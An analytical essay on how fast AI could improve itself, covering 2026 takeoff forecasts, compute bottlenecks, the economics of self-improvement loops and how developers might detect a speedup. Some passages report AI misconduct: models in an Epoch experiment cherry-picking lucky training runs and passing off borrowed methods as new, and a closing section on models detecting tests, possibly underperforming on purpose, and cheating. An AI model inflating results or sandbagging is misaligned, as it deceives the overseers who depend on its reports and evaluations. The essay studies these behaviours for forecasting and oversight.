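Davidson's takeoff model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gave a median estimate of 2.9 years from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. A commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen* noted that in the model, software usually improved by several factors of ten in the year after AI could do all the tasks. The commenter suspected that even this was too slow, because the model might treat a superintelligence as no better at research than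 the first AI able to do the whole job.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a faster takeoff in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which went from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they thought the figure was more like 75 per cent.

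The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier on 10 November, after METR attributed most of Anthropic's speedup to AI. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance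 that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They reached the date for the AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
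| Extend the growth in speedup per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration, so the forecast of an AI researcher arriving in 2027 depends only on the current pace continuing for another year or so, not on an intelligence explosion. The full model does include further acceleration and gives the earliest date, but it is less trustworthy because in August its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup by November as large as the one METR's report implied. Keeping only the runs that matched assumes that the model was right and its typical settings were wrong, but the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it had missed.

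Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

When full automation arrives is also a separate question from how fast AI improves afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The first step now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful work. He has changed his mind less about the other two, partly because a shortage of computing power could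 still slow research later on.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually argue that AI needs data from other kinds of work, which better AI research can't supply. Faster progress at an AI company isn't evidence against this, because they never expected AI research to be the hard part. His objection is a good reason to doubt the forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, but a weaker reason to doubt that one company could pull far ahead in AI research.

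Generation times also make the forecast for 2028 hard to meet. A developer whose superhuman AI researcher arrived in July 2027 would have time for only about two training runs of three months each before the end of the year. To build an AI that beats top experts at almost everything by then, the developer would need very large gains from each run, much shorter runs, or improvements that don't require a new model.

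## What slows the feedback loop

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for experiments to run and part of the progress comes from larger training runs rather than better ideas. At Anthropic, a roughly tenfold labour speedup seems to have only about doubled the pace of progress.

### From faster researchers to faster AI

The figure of ten comes from a calculation that Ajeya Cotra published in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at the company had about doubled, and Cotra worked backwards from that finding to calculate how much faster its researchers must have become.

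Cotra assumes that capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute, and that AI has sped up only the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about 0.3 from algorithms and 0.25 from compute. To double the total to 1.1 while compute still adds 0.25, algorithms would have to add 0.85, or 2.8 times their old contribution. Her own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

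Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard one in economics for production with several inputs, and assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If compute for experiments grows only at its past trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

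Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger speedup to keep the pace from falling. Anthropic had already been moving at the faster pace for several months, so Cotra raised her estimate of the required speedup to about tenfold.

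Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12, close to Cotra's result. But her result depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour counted for 70 per cent of research, a labour speedup of 4.4 would make algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast. If labour counted for 30 per cent, the same improvement would require a labour speedup of 32.

Cotra compares a tenfold labour speedup to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many staff would achieve less because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

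The same calculation also works forwards. With algorithms providing about 55 per cent of progress and the other assumptions unchanged,

overall speed multiple = 0.45 + 0.55 × √(labour speedup).

A labour speedup of 4 gives an overall multiple of 1.5, a speedup of 10 gives 2.2 and a speedup of 100 gives 5.9. These figures don't account for easy ideas running out, so a developer would need a growing labour speedup to sustain the same multiples.

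### When thinking can replace experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a stronger objection. AI research needs experiments that use a lot of computing power, so beyond some point more labour might add almost nothing. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips.

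More thinking can replace some experiments. A careful researcher can rule out bad ideas in advance, or test them on a small model before trying a large one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Labour can replace compute fairly easily when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits the use of the other. The Cobb–Douglas formula is the case where σ equals 1.

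The table shows the overall speed multiple for three values of σ. Labour and compute start with equal weight, experiment compute follows its old trend, and algorithms again provide 55 per cent of progress.

| Labour speedup | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 18 | 146 |

σ makes only a moderate difference at a labour speedup of ten, but at 1,000 it determines whether the gain is modest or explosive. We can therefore learn little from experience with today's AI researchers about what far better ones could achieve.

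Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. They therefore fitted the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year.

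Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. But researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than a certain amount of compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

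The same purchases can lead to opposite answers, depending on how compute is counted. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models become 100 times larger, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, purchases per researcher have grown 100-fold while the relative price has fallen tenfold, which gives a σ of 2. Measured in full-scale experiments, the company still runs as many per researcher as before, even though each one costs ten times as much relative to wages, which gives a σ of 0.

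The data can't show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, so the second estimate depends heavily on a guess. They also had to estimate many of the wages. The first estimate is fragile too, because another way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the dividing line.

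In newer evidence, Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That exceeds the table's limit of about 1.5 for a σ of 0.5, which holds however much labour AI supplies. Davidson concludes that the speedup rules out the strongest forms of the bottleneck argument, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he always found more plausible. He adds that some algorithms may work only in very large models. Small experiments would miss these, so AI researchers couldn't find them just by using compute more efficiently.

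The value of σ matters even more for an intelligence explosion than for a single speedup. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling for any fixed amount of compute. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement in algorithms made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also have started an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

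### More AI researchers and better ones

Research can also slow down because AI cannot do some of the work. Most models of the feedback loop treat many weak AI researchers as equal to a smaller number of good ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

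He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given number of chips can produce on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Whichever of the two improves more slowly sets the long-run pace.

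For each, Tadepalli calculates a "return", which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed numbers of people and chips. For efficiency, the return is the *R* from the discussion of a software-only explosion, applied to the cost of running AI. He estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two rates gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

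The growth in staff may also explain why Cotra raised her estimate to account for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort had to grow 2.4-fold a year to sustain the old pace of algorithmic progress, it would have to grow about elevenfold a year to sustain 2.8 times that pace.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He looked at how long METR's tasks take people and assumed that research work has the same mix of short and long tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After adjusting for the growth in horizons that comes from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

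All these figures are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of the combinations, both returns were above 1. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7, and both in another 7. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, the largest share, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty most.

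The finding that capability isn't the bottleneck is less secure than it looks from the numbers. It depends on the assumption that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, but METR measures that horizon on tasks a computer can check. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so even a return well above 1 wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

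### AI doing research alone

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could manage a whole research project, including the parts that a computer can't check. Researchers at Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published human-designed method that trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

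GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After correcting for that, the researchers credited it with 15 per cent, and even this seems to have come from adapting existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups presented borrowed or useless techniques as new. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time it hoped to save.

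Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out a good idea is still hard for AI, even when it doesn't have to come up with the idea.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review its work. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model and a further budget for experiments. It did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

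The agent tested good ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. AI reviewers spotted many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its text. It left more than half of its budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches.

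AI does far better when someone else has defined success. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make some training code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the less tightly defined problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly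 to full-sized models.

The two sets of results are compatible. Agents can try thousands of changes and keep whatever works if they have a reliable score. Otherwise they have to judge for themselves whether an approach is promising, which they still do badly. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of it comes from work with a clear score. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well, and that ideas as important as the transformer arrive only once every few years.

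### What each round loses

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving itself but friction reduces the gain from each round. An explosion would require AI to keep producing better models, each model to bring a larger gain than the last, and the process to run without losing efficiency. He expects all three conditions to break down, so that progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential.

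The feedback loop slows partly because AI can optimise one number at a time, while building a leading model means balancing many goals. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Extra agents also soon stop helping. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few could think of useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day. The agents are also so alike that they tend to try the same things. Company politics slows the loop too, because managers won't hand over billions of dollars of computing power for AI to use as it likes.

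*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the point about supervision. Some decisions in any project are new enough that the agent can't guess what people want, so someone has to tell it. If those decisions are a fixed share of the work, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort, no matter how good the agent is. In one simulation where 30 per cent of decisions were new, a much better agent cut human effort by a little over half. But the share may not stay fixed, and Liang accepts that human effort might not grow in proportion to project size if the agent learned during the project.

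Losses in one part of the loop can cancel gains in another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that a loop's strength is the product of its links' strengths, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. They also expect temporary growth spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the compute needed for that stage, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion while it lasts.

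Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September, before METR's report, that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared was 9 per cent, and they noted that it had been rising. Over 13 points, the field's long-run gain in a year, research would become about six times as productive at 15 per cent a point and about three times as productive at 9 per cent.

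The usual reply is that AI may remove each bottleneck in turn. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. As evidence, Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 points where its researchers had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred a November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and an April 2026 model's 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, the results show that Claude's judgement improved, but not that it is better than people's.

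AI can also reduce the work of checking. Anthropic already uses Claude to review code, and estimates that reviewing every change with Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Better engineering lets the same chips run more experiments, which Lambert accepts is a lasting gain. A more capable model also brings in more money, which the company can spend on chips.

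These replies are more convincing for bottlenecks of skill than for physical ones. AI may learn to choose better experiments, but each will still take time to run, and buying chips takes months or years. Running the AI researchers also takes chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. So far the replies have held up fairly well. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

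### Speed multiples of 2, 10 and 100

The table uses the square-root formula to estimate what three speed multiples would require. The fourth column shows how much of each original 40-hour week of research could still be done at human speed if AI did the rest instantly. The last column assumes that rivals keep to the old pace and copy nothing.

| Speed multiple | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Labour speedup | Work left at human speed | Time to gain a one-year lead |
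|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 8 | 5 hours | 1 year |
| 10 | 17.5 | About 310 | 8 minutes | 41 days |
| 100 | About 180 | About 33,000 | 4 seconds | 4 days |

A multiple of 2 is compatible with all the weaknesses that Kirgis, Owen and their colleagues found. People can still choose the problems and judge the results, provided this takes up no more than about an eighth of the original work. Anthropic already seems to be near this level.

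At a multiple of 10, people would have almost no time to direct the research. If setting directions takes even 5 per cent of the original work and AI can't speed it up, the labour speedup can't exceed 20 and the overall multiple can't exceed about 2.9. A multiple of 10 therefore requires AI that can do the kind of research it failed at in both tests. Forethought estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. By the same formula, that gives an overall multiple of 1.5 to 18, with a median of about 5, so 10 is within the range but well above the median. Davidson expects only 2 to 3 if progress doesn't accelerate further.

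Labour would also have to be a good substitute for experiments. With a σ of 2, a labour speedup of 54 would be enough for a multiple of 10, and one of about 680 for a multiple of 100. With a σ below about 0.8, no amount of labour could produce even a multiple of 10 unless experiment compute also grew faster.

A multiple of 100 would require algorithms to improve more than five times as fast as the top of Forethought's range. It would also require very short rounds of improvement, because a three-month training run would have to produce 25 years' worth of progress at the old rate. A narrow skill with a clear score could improve that fast for a few days, as the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's coding test suggests, but no measurement so far shows AI capability as a whole improving at close to that rate.

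## How a speedup could escape its developers' notice

Developers could miss a speedup that was so sudden it was over before their next check, or so gradual that each month looked much like the last. A sudden speedup would escape notice only at a speed multiple far higher than any measured so far, but a gradual one could do so at a multiple of two or less.

### Over between two checks

Whether developers would notice a fast takeoff of the kind Bostrom described depends largely on how often they test their systems. If a takeoff lasts three days and a company tests once a month, the chance of a test during the takeoff is about one in ten. Weekly tests raise the chance to three in seven, but a single surprising score looks much like a faulty test. To be sure of getting two scores during the takeoff, and so seeing the increase, the company would have to test every day and a half.

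In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem using the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. The number of neutrons in a chain reaction grows by itself only if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1. On 2 December 1942 *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

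Yudkowsky takes this account from a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes, and its two figures, a *k* of 1.0006 and a doubling time of two minutes, are roughly consistent. At that *k*, doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons, so each generation would have to last about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons appear far sooner, but about 0.6 per cent come from the later decay of fission products. These are delayed by about 13 seconds on average, which gives a doubling time of around a minute and a half.

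The late neutrons let Fermi's team control the pile by hand. Without them, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they arrived. Yudkowsky estimates that if *k* without them had been 0.6 per cent higher, at 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have doubled 100 times before an operator who needed ten seconds could react.

The team knew about the threshold before they reached it. From the 15th layer of the pile, they measured the neutrons after every shift and calculated a number that would fall to 1 as the pile approached the threshold. It was 390 at the 15th layer, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. Fermi predicted that the pile would pass the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. On the day it did, an assistant pulled out the last control rod in small steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step, until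 Fermi correctly announced that the next one would make it keep climbing. Instruments ran throughout, and a colleague stood ready with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod.

AI developers can take measurements too, but they have no equivalent of Fermi's calculation. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands how intelligence depends on algorithms and computing power well enough to predict which improvement would cross such a threshold. Fermi could have discovered his threshold only by crossing it if he had merely extended the line on his neutron graph or kept adding uranium to see what would happen.

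Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy from the pile. He also points out that an AI might work around an obstacle, while uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out. The comparison is weakest on timing, because a new model takes months to train.

### Only the slope changes

In August 2025, Greenblatt judged that time horizons had grown perhaps 50 per cent faster that year than historically. But the year had brought no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, so anyone waiting for a startling new model would have seen little sign of the speedup.

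A company can also miss a gradual speedup by updating its baseline too often. Suppose its pace rises by 5 per cent a month, and every quarter it compares its pace with the quarter before. Each comparison shows an increase of about 16 per cent, which is easy to put down to chance, yet after 14 months the pace has doubled. A comparison with a fixed earlier period would show the doubling, but only once the company had tested enough models to be sure of it.

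### How long confirmation takes

The numbers in this example are invented, but they are close to Anthropic's lower spring estimate of its own speedup. A company's models improve by 15 points a year on a capability index. Individual models typically score about 3 points above or below that trend because some happen to suit the tests better than others. The company knows the trend's slope exactly. Then its pace doubles to 30 points a year.

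An extra 15 points a year is only 1.25 points a month, less than half the usual scatter, so the company can't see the change from one model to the next. It has to fit a new line to the models it has tested since the change. The standard error of the new slope, which measures how far chance typically throws it off, is

3 / √(sum of (*t* − *t̄*)²),

where *t* is the date of each model in years and *t̄* is the average date. With one model at the start, one after three months and one after six, the sum is 0.25² + 0² + 0.25² = 0.125, and the standard error is about 8.5 points a year. The extra 15 points a year is only 1.8 times as large.

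Suppose the company acts only when the difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold. The table shows how often it would miss a real speedup, assuming evenly spaced models.

| New pace, compared with the old | Models tested | Expected difference in standard errors | Chance of missing the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 over six months | 1.8 | 59% |
| 2 times | 6 over a year | 4.2 | 1% |
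| 1.3 times | 6 over a year | 1.3 | 77% |
| 1.3 times | 11 over two years | 3.1 | 13% |

After six months the company would probably still be unsure that its pace had doubled. After a year it would be almost certain, but by then it would have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. It would have gained a year on any rivals that had kept to the old pace and copied nothing.

Acting on weaker evidence would save time but cause false alarms. Chance alone produces a difference of at least 1.8 standard errors about 4 per cent of the time. A company that made a fresh check every six months and acted on any difference that large would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm within five years.

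Larger speedups show up sooner. At ten times the old pace, two models released a month apart would differ by 12.5 points instead of 1.25, a gap of more than two standard errors. But in that month, developers would have made ten months of progress at the old rate. With only two models to compare, the extra gain has to reach about 8.5 points before it stands out, whatever the pace. That equals almost seven months of progress at the old rate. Gaining that much extra takes nearly seven months at twice the old pace and just over three weeks at ten times.

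A speedup is harder for real companies to detect than this example suggests, because they don't know the old slope exactly. If the company had estimated the old slope from six models over one year, the doubled pace would stand out by 3.0 standard errors after a year instead of 4.2.

It can also be unclear whether a rise comes from a single jump or a faster pace. The calculation fits a completely new line, so it allows for a jump at the time of the change. The company usually can't rule one out. If it could, a doubled pace would show at 2.8 standard errors after six months instead of 1.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted the data quite well. Lifland and colleagues report that METR, which had access to internal evidence that the public lacks,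 still would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Misjudging one's own speed

Whether staff notice a speedup before it shows in any index depends partly on how well they can judge their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use no AI.

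The programmers predicted that access to AI would cut the time a task took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. But the times they themselves reported for each task showed that tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

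The slowdown itself may apply only to people who know a large project thoroughly and were using the tools of early 2025. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations, partly by studying 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear evidence either way on the other ten. They warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would slow the same people down.

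Later models did speed people up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but by then the method no longer gave reliable results. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The trial lost many of the tasks where AI helped most, so its raw data probably understated the gain. Many programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. Suppose four tasks take an hour each without AI, and a programmer with four agents finishes them all together in two hours. The programmer gets twice as much done, even though each task takes twice as long by the clock. METR has begun to look for other measures, such as automated analysis of what coding agents did.

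Companies have relied heavily on what their staff report. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median speedup of 2 in November 2025, with a mean above 3, so a few must have given very high figures. The median was 4 in the March 2026 poll about Mythos, and by November staff were informally reporting about 12. These figures come from different groups and different questions. If staff always exaggerated by the same proportion, the speedup would really have grown sixfold, but nobody has shown that the error stays constant. Staff may judge better as they gain experience with the tools, and Anthropic's employees may overrate their own company's product.

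Errors of this kind have a proportionally smaller effect on the estimate of overall pace. The programmers in the trial overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true speedup would be 8 instead of 12, and the square-root formula would give an overall speed multiple of 2.0 instead of 2.4. If they overrated it threefold, the multiple would be about 1.6.

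People who overestimate their own speed will report a speedup too early, but past exaggeration makes their later reports easy to dismiss. After the 2025 trial, a sceptic had good reason to discount any speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, and would have kept discounting such reports after they became roughly true.

### A survey of 16 people

A survey can also make AI look less capable than staff believe it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

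METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, reports that five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the people who had given the reassuring answer, "unlikely". One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this missing answer as a no.

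The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent. The survey also told employees that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could push people towards reassuring answers. Citing the 2025 trial, it also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, especially about a model they had not used for long. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent. METR's own survey of AI use at work, run between February and April, covered 349 researchers, engineers and managers.

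METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Neither the public nor outside researchers can provide similar reassurance about a model that a company keeps for internal use.

METR's objection that matters most for detecting a speedup was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong threshold. AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. No employee would call that full automation, but METR thought it could speed up AI progress enormously. A company that watches only for AI that can replace a researcher could miss a large speedup that happens before then.

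### When tests run out of room

Anthropic turned to a survey because it could no longer learn much from its tests, and other developers face the same problem. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI's research abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

A test gets less informative as models approach the top of its scale. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and scores follow the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use. A gain in capability that lifts a model from 50 to 60 per cent would lift a model at 95 per cent only to about 96.6. Chance typically moves a score of 50 per cent by 5 points, which is half the gain at that level. It moves a score of 95 per cent by about 2.2 points, which is more than the gain of about 1.6. The test would need about seven times as many tasks to measure the gain at 95 per cent as well as it does at 50.

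METR's time horizons ran into this limit early in 2026. METR acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few tasks even in its enlarged set. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. A model could have been half a year ahead of or behind the trend without METR being able to tell. Cotra also points out that nobody had measured how long many of the longest tasks took people, so their human times were guesses.

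Harder tests take time to build. If METR wanted three professionals to try each of 50 new week-long tasks, it would need 150 weeks of skilled work. Several people could share that work, but at recent rates the time horizons of leading models would double every 3.6 months while they did it. For its November update METR added much longer tasks, but the time a human would need for many of them was estimated rather than measured.

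The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did badly on them. They failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but a count of useful designs would miss early progress, because a model that came close to a useful design would score zero, the same as one that was nowhere near.

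An uneven scale can also hide a speedup. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model improving at a constant rate would seem to improve quickly within that range and then slow down. If its real pace rose just as it left the range, the two effects could cancel out, leaving a straight line on the graph. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best professionals, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. That could distort the doubling time, and outsiders lack the data to check.

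### Models that hold back

All these methods assume that models try their best on tests. If every model deliberately underperformed by the same number of points, measured capability would be lower but would rise at the same pace. To make a doubled pace of 30 points a year look like the old 15, each new model would have to underperform by more than the last, reaching 15 points after a year.

METR notes in its 2026 progress report that AI systems can usually detect when they are being tested, and that they behave better when they do. It warns that capable models may also limit their performance on other tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether a model behaves well and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked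 like a trap. A model would need this skill to underperform selectively, but the result doesn't show that any model hid its abilities. A model could behave well on the first kind of test and perform at its best on the second, and its capability score would still be accurate.

One check is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

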